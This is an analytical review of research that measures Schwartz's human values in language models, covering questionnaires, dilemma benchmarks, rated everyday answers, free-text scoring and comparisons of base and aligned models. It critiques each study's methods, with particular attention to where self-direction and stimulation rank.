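Keqing Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) covered far more developers in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (The value-conflict study described earlier is by a separate group, led by Kaicheng Zhang.) Keqing Zhang's group tested 23 models they class as closed and 83 open ones on 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of opinions on religion, politics, economics and social life. They converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values and did the same for about 95,000 human respondents.

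The researchers asked each question with 625 different backgrounds, covering every combination of four circumstances (economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and position in a hierarchy) at five levels each. This took about 151,000 queries per model. The backgrounds described a person in a situation, so most of the answers concern a persona. The researchers also measured a neutral baseline without a background, but the article does not specify which set of answers produced the ranks below.

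| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | | |
| DeepSeek Chat | Stimulation | Self-direction | Achievement |
| Doubao 1.5 | Universalism | Stimulation | Self-direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Universalism | Hedonism | Benevolence |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Stimulation | Achievement | Conformity |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Achievement | Stimulation | Conformity |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Stimulation | Self-direction | Hedonism |
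| GPT-4o | Stimulation | Universalism | Achievement |
| GPT-4o mini | Stimulation | Hedonism | Self-direction |
| GPT-4.1 | Stimulation | Hedonism | Self-direction |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stimulation | Self-direction | Hedonism |
| GPT-5 | Stimulation | Hedonism | Universalism |
| Kimi K2 | Stimulation | Self-direction | Hedonism |
| **Open** | | | |
| GLM-4 9B | Stimulation | Self-direction | Achievement |
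| Hunyuan 4B | Stimulation | Universalism | Benevolence |
| Hunyuan 7B | Hedonism | Power | Benevolence |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Achievement | Benevolence | Hedonism |
| Llama 3 8B | Achievement | Self-direction | Universalism |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Achievement | Benevolence | Hedonism |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Self-direction | Achievement | Stimulation |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Self-direction | Universalism | Hedonism |
| Qwen3 4B | Achievement | Benevolence | Universalism |
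| Qwen3 8B | Self-direction | Stimulation | Achievement |

Stimulation ranks first for nine of the twelve closed models and in the top three for eleven. Self-direction ranks in the top three for seven closed models but first for none. The ten open models vary more. Stimulation ranks first for two, self-direction for three and achievement for four.

Benevolence usually ranks near the top on the PVQ, but it ranks in the top three for only one closed model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Conformity ranks in the top three only for the two Claude models, and security doesn't for any of the 22 models.

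### Why stimulation ranks first here and low on the PVQ

On the PVQ, people rank stimulation thirteenth of nineteen values, and the six models that answered with value-anchor personas ranked it between tenth and sixteenth. Both results can be correct if the two instruments measure different things under the same name.

In the survey-based table, "Rank 1" seems to mean the value with the highest average score. The researchers converted each answer to a number from 0 to 1 and then averaged the questions they had assigned to each value:

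*score of a value = total score on its questions ÷ number of its questions*

The methods section also gives a formula that scores each question as +1, -1 or 0 towards a value and adds up the scores without dividing by the number of questions, so values with more questions could reach larger totals. But the few model scores printed in the article lie between 0 and 1, which fits averages better than totals.

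Neither formula adjusts for questions that almost everyone agrees with. A value measured by such questions will rank high for most respondents, whatever their priorities. To correct for this, the researchers would have to compare each value score with the typical human score for that value before ranking. Mean-centring would not help, because it leaves the order of a respondent's values unchanged.

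The choice of questions matters even more. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1 assigned questions to values by majority vote, and the article describes no check by human coders. Four of these five models also appear in the table above.

The article gives one example of a question that counts towards stimulation, about how important friends are in the respondent's life. All five models assigned it to both stimulation and conformity, which are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, and an answer of "very important" adds a full point to each. The question isn't about excitement, novelty or challenge, and friendship seems to fit benevolence better. The full list of questions is in the study's public code.

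The stimulation score may depend on only a few questions. When the researchers measured how far various interventions shifted two small models' values, every figure for stimulation was a multiple of 0.125. Two questions with five answer options each would produce such steps, while an average over dozens of questions rarely would. The friends question has four options, so it fits this pattern only if the answers to it did not change or moved from one end of the scale to the other. The figures for power move in steps of about one sixth, which is consistent with two questions with four options each.

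With so few questions, one popular item can decide a value's rank. Suppose stimulation had two questions, one of them about the importance of friends. A respondent who called friends "very important" (1.00) and gave a middling answer to the other question (0.50) would score 0.75 on stimulation, even with no taste for adventure.

The same study's human results are the clearest reason for caution. Keqing Zhang and colleagues sorted the respondents into five groups of people with similar values.

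| Human respondents | Share | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | Universalism | Power | Conformity |
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | Power | Universalism | Conformity |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | Power | Self-direction | Universalism |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | Self-direction | Stimulation | Universalism |
| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | Universalism | Tradition | Conformity |
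| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | Stimulation | Power | Self-direction |

Power ranks second for people overall and first or second in three groups that together make up 62 per cent of respondents. In the PVQ-RR benchmark, the two forms of power rank last. Benevolence ranks first in that benchmark but is missing from every top three here. The samples differ, but that difference is unlikely to explain why power moves from last to second.

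The group descriptions are another reason for doubt. The text describes the Curious Idealists as high in stimulation and self-direction, and the Driven Achievers as high in power and self-direction, but neither group's top three includes the two values attributed to it.

Achievement's rank also varies. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that earlier Schwartz-based studies found that models oppose power and achievement, but here achievement ranks first for Claude Opus 4.6 and four open models. Stimulation is not especially prominent on a third instrument either. In *Value Portrait* (2025), which covers 44 models, most models rank benevolence, security and self-direction highest.

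The table therefore does not show that the low PVQ rank for stimulation is wrong. Comparisons within the survey data are more reliable, because models and people answered the same questions. Stimulation is in the top three for eleven closed models but not for people overall, so the models seem to answer the stimulation questions differently from people. The meaning of that difference depends on the content of the questions.

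### How prompts and step-by-step reasoning change the scores

The stimulation score also changes easily with the prompt. Keqing Zhang and colleagues found that scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most with the circumstances described, while those for universalism and benevolence hardly changed. Under severe pressure, stimulation fell along with achievement and hedonism.

They also report the effect of prompts on two small models in two tests each. For Llama 3.2 3B, stimulation shifted by 0.500 in the first test and 0.625 in the second, and self-direction by 0.292 and 0.259. For Qwen2.5 7B, stimulation shifted by 0.500 and 1.000, and self-direction by 0.563 and 0.451. Stimulation shifted more than self-direction in three of the four comparisons.

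The researchers interpret this as a sign that the value is flexible. Measuring the value with only a few questions would have a similar effect, because one changed answer moves an average of two items much more than an average of twenty. Until someone separates these explanations, the result is better evidence of how stable the score is than of how firmly models hold the value.

To study the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared direct answers with answers to a prompt that ended "Let's think step by step". With the step-by-step prompt, hedonism rose most, by 0.056 on the scale from 0 to 1, followed by achievement, which rose by 0.047. Power fell by 0.014. They conclude that reasoning shifts models towards conservation and self-enhancement and leaves openness largely unaffected.

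This conclusion holds for openness only if hedonism is excluded from the group, because hedonism rose more than any other value. The changes are also small. A rise of 0.056 would be about 0.28 of a point on the PVQ's six-point scale. The changes for self-direction and stimulation appear in a chart but not in the text.

Reasoning reduced overall sensitivity to circumstances from 1.58 to 1.39, or about 12 per cent, although sensitivity to risk rose by 13 per cent. A chatbot that reasons by default may therefore appear to have steadier values than a competitor's chatbot only because reasoning is switched on.

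Training a model to reason is different from prompting it to do so. In *Value Portrait*, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini scored significantly higher on benevolence than the average of its other GPT models. These are different models, so other differences in their training could explain the gap.

### Developer, size and version

Differences in model size can be mistaken for differences between developers, as Alibaba's Qwen models show. In Qwen2.5, achievement ranks first in the 3-billion-parameter (3B) model and no openness value other than hedonism is in its top three, while self-direction ranks first in the 7B and 14B models. Qwen3 changes in the same way between 4B and 8B. A study that tested only Alibaba's smallest model would reach a different conclusion about the developer than one that tested a larger model.

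The effect of model size varies between families. Stimulation ranks first in Tencent's Hunyuan 4B but outside the top three in the 7B version. In the value-anchor results on the PVQ-RR, self-direction in thought ranked fifth in the larger Llama 3.1 model and eleventh in the smaller one, but eighth in the larger Gemma 2 model and fourth in the smaller one. *Value Portrait* found that, within a family, larger models had clearer preferences, while smaller ones scored similarly on all the values. Ranks from small models may therefore reflect very small differences in scores.

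Stimulation ranks first in all six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. It also ranks first in two Chinese models, DeepSeek Chat and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and Kimi K2 has the same top three values in the same order as GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results fit poorly with a simple divide between American and Chinese models. Self-direction ranks less consistently across OpenAI's models. It is in the top three for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-4o or GPT-5.

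The value rankings of Anthropic's two models differ only in the order of stimulation and achievement. Their answers were also the most scattered among the closed models, with a dispersion of 0.453 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.480 for Opus 4.6, compared with at most 0.221 for the others. The table has no uncertainty intervals for individual values, so the swap could be noise.

Some models differ substantially overall, although Keqing Zhang and colleagues emphasise how closely advanced models cluster. Across the ten values, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 lies 0.536 from the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro lies 1.505 from it, so the two models are at least 0.969 apart. That is 1.8 times the study's typical distance between people (0.527). These overall distances don't show how much of the gap comes from openness to change, and with one model from each company, the gap can't be attributed to the developer.

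The researchers fit a regression that could help separate these influences. For each value, it predicts a model's neutral score from the model's size, its family and whether developers trained it to follow instructions. But the article doesn't report the coefficients, the sizes of the closed models are estimates, and the equation has no term for model version.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) makes no claims about developers. It reports results for each configuration, meaning a particular model version with its prompt format, software and settings. Such details can affect results. Swapping the order of two options significantly changed models' choices in all 18 configurations with enough data, with ten favouring the first option and eight the second. If this bias extends to survey questions, a model that favours the first option would be more likely to call friends "very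 important" because that answer comes first, which would raise its stimulation score.

Kaicheng Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the developer's effect. They gave the same prompt to two models from each of four developers, so differences between companies could be compared with differences between one company's own models. ByteDance's newer model is a "Lite" version, so its two models may differ in size as well as version. If each model was run only once, the study also didn't measure how much a model's answers ordinarily vary.

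## Choices in value conflicts and replies to everyday requests

When current chat models give advice on a dilemma, self-direction is stronger than in their questionnaire answers. It ranks ahead of conformity in most models, but behind benevolence and usually behind security. Stimulation stays low. These results come mainly from one study of ten models, in which another language model scored the replies. When models rate prewritten answers to everyday questions, self-direction again ranks near the top and stimulation ranks in the middle, about level with conformity.

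### Why choices and ratings can disagree

Respondents to a questionnaire can rate every value highly. GPT-4 did this when it answered under various surnames, and six values tied for first place. A dilemma breaks such ties by making the respondent choose one value over another.

Choices in value conflicts also depend on the stakes. Someone may rate independence above security and still accept a locked cockpit door, because the danger is large and the loss of freedom is small.

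How often a model favours a value also depends on the competing value. Suppose a model sides with self-direction in 80 per cent of its conflicts with conformity and 20 per cent of its conflicts with benevolence. Self-direction would have a success rate of 80 per cent in a test that contains only conformity dilemmas, but 50 per cent in a test with an equal mix of both kinds, although the model's priorities are the same.

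### Twelve conflicts for ten models

Kaicheng Zhang and colleagues, whose PVQ-40 results suggested that current models rank conformity above self-direction, also tested the same ten models on a set of dilemmas. The dilemmas covered 12 pairs of values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. They paired self-direction and stimulation each with security, conformity and tradition, hedonism with only conformity and tradition, and power and achievement each with benevolence and universalism.

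For each pair, the researchers wrote three scenario templates, set in public life, at work and in personal relationships. GPT-4o turned every template into five stories for each version of the test, which produced 1,440 questions per model. Only 180 are plain dilemmas, which end with the question of what the people involved should do and why. In the others, the model is told to speak for one side, forced to choose in an emergency, or invited to praise or criticise a value.

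GPT-4o also rated each reply from 1 to 6 on how much its writer resembled someone guided by each of the two conflicting values. The researchers then mean-centred these ratings across all of a model's scenario replies to get a conflict score for each value.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, three data science students rated 150 of the replies. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.75, about as well as the students' ratings correlated with each other (0.76). Both figures are averages over ten values, with about 30 replies per value if the sample was balanced, so they don't show how accurately GPT-4o scores self-direction or stimulation.

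### A surveillance dilemma

In one conflict between self-direction and security, a government proposes to monitor everyone's data to prevent terrorism. Two invented replies from a model whose average rating is 3.7 illustrate the scoring.

The first reply recommends monitoring only named suspects, with a court's permission. GPT-4o rates it 5 for both security and self-direction, so each value scores +1.3. The second reply backs the whole proposal. GPT-4o rates it 6 for security and 2 for self-direction, so security scores +2.3 and self-direction scores -1.7.

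The conflict scores measure how much weight a reply gives each value, not which value wins, so a compromise can score well on both. The plain dilemmas allow a model to offer one. In the real data, self-direction and all three of its opponents scored above average, which suggests that the models often gave weight to both sides. They gave much less weight to power, which scored far below average.

The researchers also had the models argue for one side, for example as a security official or a civil-rights activist. Across all scenarios, self-direction averaged +1.85 when the model argued for it and -0.33 when it argued for the opposing side. Security averaged +2.30 and +0.72, respectively, in the same two conditions. Even when models argued for freedom or excitement, they usually kept some concern for safety.

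Stimulation moved further, from -1.16 to +1.44, but the result varied by model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both reached +2.29 when speaking for stimulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached only +0.20. Under a stronger prompt to treat a single value as their supreme principle, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max ranked each of the ten values first when the prompt named it. Stimulation had previously ranked eighth for GPT-5.2 and fifth for Qwen3-Max.

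These changes are large compared with the differences between values. Without a persona, self-direction scores 1.86 points above stimulation. Switching sides moves self-direction by 2.18 points and stimulation by 2.60. The ranking in plain dilemmas is therefore a default that an instruction can easily override.

### Self-direction moves ahead of conformity

The table shows the ten models' average scores in the plain dilemmas. The shifts compare a value's relative priority in the dilemmas with its priority on the PVQ-40.

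| Value | Opponents | Conflict score | Average shift from PVQ-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Power, achievement | +2.07 | +0.64 (up in all 10 models) |
| Universalism | Power, achievement | +1.90 | -0.53 (down in 8) |
| Security | Self-direction, stimulation | +1.85 | Charted only |
| **Self-direction** | Security, conformity, tradition | **+1.30** | **+0.65 (up in 8)** |
| Conformity | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | +0.86 | -0.99 (down in 9) |
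| Tradition | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | +0.80 | +0.78 (up in all 10) |
| **Stimulation** | Security, conformity, tradition | **-0.56** | **Charted only** |
| Achievement | Benevolence, universalism | -0.66 | Charted only |
| Hedonism | Conformity, tradition | -1.41 | Charted only |
| Power | Benevolence, universalism | -1.69 | -0.38 (down in 9) |

Self-direction ranks fourth on average and between third and fifth in every model. It ranks above conformity in eight of the ten models, all except the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.2, where the difference is small. Benevolence ranks above self-direction in all ten models, and security ranks above self-direction in all but Qwen3-Max.

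Stimulation ranks seventh or eighth in every model, below security, conformity and tradition. According to the text, seven models shifted in the same direction on stimulation, but it gives neither the direction nor the average shift. The average shifts for the ten values must add up to zero, and the six that are printed add up to +0.17. The other four, including stimulation, therefore average about -0.04, though any one of them could have risen if the others fell by more.

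The article's separate table of ranks for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max doesn't fully match these scores. The table ranks self-direction fourth for both models, but by score it is fifth for GPT-5.2 and third for Qwen3-Max. Stimulation is fifth for Qwen3-Max in the table but seventh by score. Differences of one or two places between models therefore mean little.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the shifts as a move from abstract ideals to practical priorities. Another explanation is that the task changed from comparing portraits with the model's own guidelines to advising other people. An assistant can tell people to make their own decisions even if it would not describe itself as self-reliant. The rise in self-direction may therefore reflect respect for other people's independence, with no change in how much the model values its own.

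Tradition's rise probably has a similar cause. One PVQ-40 item describes a person who follows their religious faith. A chatbot can hardly claim to do that, but it can still advise someone to take their family's customs seriously.

The choice of pairs limits what the ranking can show. No template pairs self-direction with benevolence, so benevolence's higher score doesn't mean that models chose it over self-direction. The templates pair benevolence only with power and achievement, which people and models tend to rank low. Self-direction and conformity can be compared more directly because three of the 36 templates pair them, but each value's score also includes conflicts with other values.

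The design of Tang and Yeh's *CoopValue* would fill this gap. Its 1,778 scenarios require several agents to cooperate and cover every pair of Schwartz's ten values, including self-direction against benevolence. Tang and Yeh tested 24 models from eight families. The scenarios separate cooperation for mutual benefit, cooperation between competitors and cooperation that helps others but disadvantages the helper, so the same pair of values can be compared under different incentives.

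### Forced choices under pressure

In the pressure version of the dilemmas, the model receives an urgent message from a commander. The prompt rules out compromise, so the model must pick one value at the expense of the other. This is the study's only test that requires a choice between two values.

Both openness values, stimulation and self-direction, fell in most models. Stimulation fell in nine of the ten, by 0.32 on average (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.52), but rose by 0.25 in Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Self-direction fell in seven, but its average change appears only in a chart. Hedonism fell in all ten, by 0.47 on average. Security rose in all ten, by 0.58, and conformity rose in eight, with an average gain of 0.33.

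These changes make self-direction's lead over conformity uncertain. With scores centred across the ten values, self-direction scores 0.85 in the plain dilemmas and conformity 0.41. Under pressure, conformity rises to about 0.74, so it would overtake self-direction if self-direction fell by more than 0.11 on average.

The wording may favour security, because a warning that delay will cause "total systemic failure" describes a threat to safety, whatever the original dilemma was about. To test this, the researchers gave Qwen3-Max a milder version that said time was limited and discouraged compromise but didn't mention a catastrophe. The resulting shifts across the ten values correlated at 0.74 with those from the standard prompt, so the threat probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, at least in Qwen3-Max. However, the correlation doesn't show how much of security's rise remained under the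 milder version.

Tradition, which belongs to the conservation group along with security and conformity, fell by 0.54. In an emergency, safety and rules seem to take priority over inherited customs, so describing the result as a general move from openness to conservation would be misleading.

### Defending a value against criticism

The researchers also told the models that critics see a value as harmful or as an obstacle to social progress, and asked them to discuss its downsides. GPT-4o rated each reply's attitude to the value from -2 (strong rejection) to +2 (strong defence).

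Self-direction and stimulation differed sharply. Self-direction averaged +0.57 overall, and no model's average for it was negative. Only universalism scored higher, at +0.79. Stimulation had a negative average in all ten models, as did hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition. Benevolence averaged +0.24 and security +0.03, and each had a negative average in half of the models.

Self-direction ranks above benevolence and security on resistance to criticism but below both in the plain dilemmas. A model can defend a principle in general and still give it less weight when safety is at risk.

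The prompt names the value without defining it, which may account for part of the difference. "Stimulation" is vague without Schwartz's definition, and "conformity" and "power" often have negative associations in ordinary English, while "self-direction" sounds more favourable. Conformity still averaged -0.11 and power -0.06 when the models considered arguments in favour of a value, and this fits the explanation. A fairer test would describe the values in equally neutral terms.

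### Multiple choice and written advice

The format of the answer can also change which value a model favours. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConflictScope, a tool that generates dilemmas between any two values in a set the researcher chooses. According to a third-party summary of the paper, models favoured protective values such as harmlessness less, and personal values such as user autonomy more, in open-ended replies than in multiple-choice answers.

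User autonomy concerns the user's freedom to decide, whereas the PVQ measures self-direction by how much respondents care about their own freedom. The values also came from outside Schwartz's theory, so the result doesn't show where self-direction ranks among his ten. Still, it suggests that multiple-choice tests could underestimate how much weight models give to people's independence when writing advice.

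### Rating answers to everyday questions

*Value Portrait* replaces the portraits with answers to realistic questions. Its 104 questions come equally from four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum about personal disputes, and the Dear Abby advice column. Half were therefore addressed to people rather than chatbots. GPT-4o wrote five contrasting answers to each question, for a total of 520 items.

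The researchers recruited 681 people to find out which values the items measure. About 46 people rated each answer by how similar it was to their own thoughts, and all participants completed the 21-item PVQ. An answer counts as a measure of self-direction if people who value self-direction more tend to agree with it more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. This differs from the usual practice of having annotators or a language model decide which value a text expresses.

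Each of the 44 models then rated the same answers with six versions of the prompt. The table averages the mean-centred scores of the 27 models in the article's main results table.

| Value | Average centred score |
|---|---|
| Benevolence | +0.43 |
| **Self-direction** | **+0.31** |
| Universalism | +0.27 |
| Security | +0.26 |
| **Stimulation** | **+0.07** |
| Conformity | +0.05 |
| Hedonism | -0.10 |
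| Power | -0.16 |
| Achievement | -0.26 |
| Tradition | -0.35 |

Self-direction ranks second, but its lead over security is only 0.05 of a scale point. It scores higher than security in 16 of the 27 models, lower in ten and the same in one. Its lead over conformity is clearer, at about a quarter of a point, and appears in 22 models.

Stimulation is almost level with conformity. It scores below self-direction in 24 models, so the usual gap between the two openness values holds here too. One of the exceptions is a 2024 version of Mistral Small, which scored +0.45 on stimulation and -0.38 on self-direction. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, which is not in the table, shows the same reversal (+0.60 and -0.39).

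The gap between self-direction and stimulation was wider in models that reason before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's self-direction score rose from 0.40 to 0.71 with thinking mode on, while its stimulation score fell from 0.09 to -0.06. The thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored higher on self-direction than the ordinary version (0.64 against 0.53) and lower on stimulation (-0.20 against -0.15).

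### What the everyday items measure

*Value Portrait* had models rate answers they had not written. This material is more concrete than a PVQ portrait, but the scores are still self-reports, so the benchmark doesn't show how often a model's own advice favours independence or novelty.

The link between some items and their values is also puzzling. One answer suggests urban exploration and geocaching as cheap thrills for a person who spends money out of boredom. It sounds like a good item for stimulation, but its correlation with that value was 0.275, just under the threshold. An answer describing love as emotional connection and constant nurturing did qualify, with a correlation of 0.309, although it doesn't mention excitement or novelty.

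Chance may explain some of these matches. With 46 raters, two unrelated measures show a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction about 4 per cent of the time. The researchers tested 520 answers against ten values. Of the 5,200 correlations, 549 were at least that strong, and chance alone could produce roughly 220. Their selection criteria did not correct for the number of tests.

The researchers offer some evidence that the matches follow Schwartz's theory. When an answer correlated with two values in the same direction, those values were next to each other or two places apart on the circle in 84 per cent of cases. But people's scores on neighbouring values tend to rise together, so an answer that correlated with one value by chance would often correlate with its neighbour too. Testing the matches on a new group of raters would be stronger evidence, because most chance correlations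 would disappear.

The project also gives reason to doubt value scores that come only from a language model's judgement. In an early attempt, the researchers told GPT-4o to write answers as a person guided by a particular value, but only 9 of 80 answers appealed to people who held that value. The researchers also tested small samples from two existing datasets. The original label matched people's values for one of 20 items from ValueNet and two of 20 from FULCRA.

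In the conflict study, GPT-4o judged how much each writer resembled someone devoted to self-direction. The students' agreement with GPT-4o shows that they recognised similar values in the text, but people who prize self-direction might still give different advice.

### Values read from free text

Other researchers measure values from what models write without prompting them to choose or rate anything. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics with Large Language Models*, divide a text into short statements that express a value, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights. A model they trained for the purpose, ValueLlama, then estimates whether each statement supports or opposes a given value:

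*statement score = probability of support − probability of opposition*

A value's score is the average over all relevant statements. On test items with values new to it, ValueLlama correctly judged relevance in 90 per cent of cases and support or opposition in 91.5 per cent.

Ye and colleagues applied the method to 17 models and compared the results with questionnaire scores. On the questionnaires, nearly all of Schwartz's values correlated positively with each other, because some models rated everything highly. The free-text scores fitted Schwartz's circle better, with neighbouring values correlating positively and distant values negatively. Self-direction also correlated more strongly with individualism, a related value from another theory (0.61, compared with 0.21 on questionnaires).

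The better fit may come partly from the measuring tool, ValueLlama. It was trained on existing value questionnaires and labelled examples, and the researchers suggest that it picked up the relations between values during training. If so, its scores could reproduce Schwartz's circle even where the models' own writing did not follow the circle closely.

A test on people's writing gives little independent support for the method's openness scores. The researchers applied the method to 791 blogs and compared its scores with those from an established dictionary that counts words related to each value. For openness to change as a group, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.04, too low to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. The dictionary makes obvious mistakes, such as counting any mention of money as a sign of valuing power, so the disagreement doesn't show which tool is wrong.

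### Creativity, adaptability and risk-taking

The free-text method later led some of the same researchers to a value system that does not start from Schwartz's theory. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected the values that language models express in writing and looked for groups of values that rise and fall together. They measured 33 models, each with 21 prompts that assigned different values, for a total of 693 combinations.

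The analysis grouped the values into five factors: Social Responsibility, Risk-Taking, Rule-Following, Self-Competence and Rationality. Risk-Taking is the closest to openness to change. The table lists its main values and their loadings, which measure how strongly each value is connected to the factor.

| Value | Loading on Risk-Taking |
|---|---|
| Challenge | 0.812 |
| Boldness | 0.804 |
| Adventure | 0.798 |
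| Change | 0.730 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.728 |
| Flexibility | 0.721 |
| Stability | -0.701 |

Most of these values resemble stimulation more than self-direction. Challenge is part of Schwartz's definition of stimulation, and adventure appears in its PVQ items. The self-direction values of creativity and independence are not among the main values listed for the factor. Risk-Taking correlates negatively with Rule-Following, Social Responsibility and Rationality. Its negative correlation with Rule-Following resembles the conflict between openness and conformity on Schwartz's circle.

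Flexibility is the closest of these values to adaptability, which Schwartz's questionnaires do not measure. Its loading means that the model-and-prompt combinations whose writing favours adventure also tend to favour flexibility. Much of that pattern probably comes from the values assigned to the models, since each model answered in 21 different roles. The loading does not measure how highly models rank flexibility or how well they adjust when circumstances change.

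The five factors aren't yet an established alternative to Schwartz's values. On a standard measure of how well a structure fits the data, they scored 0.68, while Schwartz's four groups scored 0.56 and his ten values scored 0.23. Researchers usually look for at least 0.90. The comparison also favoured the five factors, because Schwartz's values had to be matched to the new system's list of words by similarity of meaning.

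Neither ConflictScope nor the lexical system uses Schwartz's values, so user autonomy and flexibility can't be ranked alongside self-direction, benevolence and security. The conflict study does use them, but its score doesn't isolate creativity. The definition GPT-4o received describes self-direction as "choosing, creating, exploring", and a reply to the surveillance dilemma can score highly for self-direction by defending privacy alone. A dilemma about creativity would need to put an original idea at stake, such as a designer's choice between a new approach and the one their employer expects.

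## Base models compared with their aligned versions

All ten models in the conflict study are aligned, as are most of those in the questionnaire studies, so their results don't show whether the usual ranking comes from pretraining or from later training. Alignment may lower self-direction and stimulation and raise conformity and security. The most direct way to test this is to put the same questions to a base model and to the aligned model its developer made from it.

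Results from a few such pairs support only part of this suspicion. After alignment, security became a more common justification for decisions about work in OLMo2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, but conformity seems to have become less common. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, pressure raised stimulation in the base model and lowered it in the aligned one. The evidence on self-direction is weakest because its scores for these pairs appear only in charts, if at all.

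Alignment training could raise or lower the rank of openness-to-change values. Developers train assistants to follow instructions and avoid giving dangerous advice, which could favour conformity and security. They also train assistants to respect users' choices and help with creative work, which could favour self-direction. Little in an assistant's job corresponds to stimulation.

Alignment usually has at least two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model on example requests with good answers. In preference training, the developer trains it to favor answers that people, or another model, rated above the alternatives. Comparing a base model with its aligned version measures the combined effect of these stages. Separating their effects requires a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved between the two stages.

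### Why a base model is hard to question

A base model given a questionnaire item may produce a rating, or it may continue the text with another item, because questionnaires contain lists of items. It hasn't been trained to treat "you" as referring to itself, so a rating may describe whatever kind of respondent the text suggests. Small changes in layout or wording can make the prompt resemble a different kind of document, which may change the answer.

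Researchers can get value ratings from a base model in several ways, each with a drawback. They can put completed examples before the question, but the ratings in the examples may influence the answer. They can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the permitted answers, but this always yields a score, even if the model was far more likely to continue with something else. Or they can let the model write freely and have a second model rate the text, but the score then depends on the second model's judgment.

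Random answering also distorts a comparison by pulling scores toward the middle of the scale. Suppose a base model would rate self-direction at 5.5 and stimulation at 2.5 on the PVQ's six-point scale if it always addressed the question, but it answers half the items at random. Random answers average 3.5, so its scores would be 4.5 and 3.0. If alignment then taught it only to answer properly, the scores would move to 5.5 and 2.5, and an analyst would wrongly report that both values had changed. Self-direction ranks above stimulation both before and after alignment, so comparing ranks is safer here than comparing scores.

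A base model's errors may not be random, however. A preference for whichever option comes first can change ranks as well as scores.

### Role conflicts at three stages of training

Shin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *ROLECONFLICTBENCH*, tested three versions each of OLMo2-32B and Qwen3-30B, labeled base, supervised and instruct, along with four closed models from OpenAI and Google. They mainly wanted to know whether a model's advice depends on the urgency of a situation or on a fixed preference for certain social roles. The analysis of values is a smaller part of the study.

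Each story puts two of a person's roles in conflict. In one, a scientist finally gets a week with a rare detector, but the family leaves for the Hajj that same week, and a doctor has warned that this may be the scientist's last chance to go. The benchmark covers 65 roles in five domains: family, occupation, society, personal relationships and religion. GPT-4.1 wrote nine stories for each of 1,546 pairs of roles, one for each combination of three urgency levels on each side, for a total of 13,914 stories.

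The model chooses which role the person should put first, gives a reason, and names the value behind its decision. The prompt defines Schwartz's ten values for this purpose. The model therefore labels its own answers, and the researchers describe no separate check of the labels. Each label records the value the model gives as its justification, so a value that matters but is seldom the main reason would rarely appear.

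The full counts for GPT-4.1 show how few values the stories bring out.

| Value | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 8,763 | 53.6% |
| Security | 3,627 | 22.2% |
| Universalism | 2,370 | 14.5% |
| Tradition | 714 | 4.4% |
| Conformity | 435 | 2.7% |
| Achievement | 248 | 1.5% |
| **Self-direction** | **202** | **1.2%** |
| **Stimulation** | **0** | **0%** |
| Hedonism | 0 | 0% |
| Power | 0 | 0% |

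There are more labels than stories because the model sometimes output two values for one story. Self-direction ranks seventh. Of its 202 labels, 171 concern religious roles and one concerns a family case.

Self-direction labels can also depend on who is asking. In a separate test, the researchers told GPT-4.1 the user's race or gender. In one story, a scientist's work conflicted with an annual family celebration. GPT-4.1 advised White and Black users to put science first, citing self-direction, but advised Asian and Hispanic users to put the family first, citing benevolence.

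Stimulation was absent from the answers of all ten models, including two base models that had not gone through alignment. Alignment therefore can't explain the absence in the base models, though Shin and colleagues suggest that it suppresses stimulation, along with hedonism and power. A simpler explanation is that the researchers built the stories from each role's obligations, such as checking on worried parents or finishing a court order, and excitement is rarely a sensible reason for choosing one obligation over another. Because no model gave answers labeled as stimulation, the benchmark can't show whether alignment lowers it.

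### What changed in OLMo2

OLMo2 gives the clearest comparison of the training stages because its three checkpoints come from one line of training and were tested with the same stories, the same prompt and a temperature of 0.

| Share of labels in OLMo2 | Base | Supervised | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, family cases | 37% | 64% | 83% |
| Security, work cases | 55% | 82% | 78% |

Security rose only during supervised fine-tuning, then fell four points in later training. Benevolence rose 27 points during supervised fine-tuning and another 19 in later training. The Allen Institute's later training of the instruct model included both preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so the comparison can separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of later training but can't isolate the effect of preference training.

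Security rose after alignment, but conformity appeared to decline. The base model had cited conformity fairly often in several domains, unlike the other models. Shin and colleagues conclude that OLMo2's alignment "heavily penalizes risk-taking and rule-following". The claim about rule-following fits the apparent decline in conformity and contradicts the idea that alignment makes models more conformist. The value labels don't support the claim about risk-taking, because stimulation was already absent in the base model.

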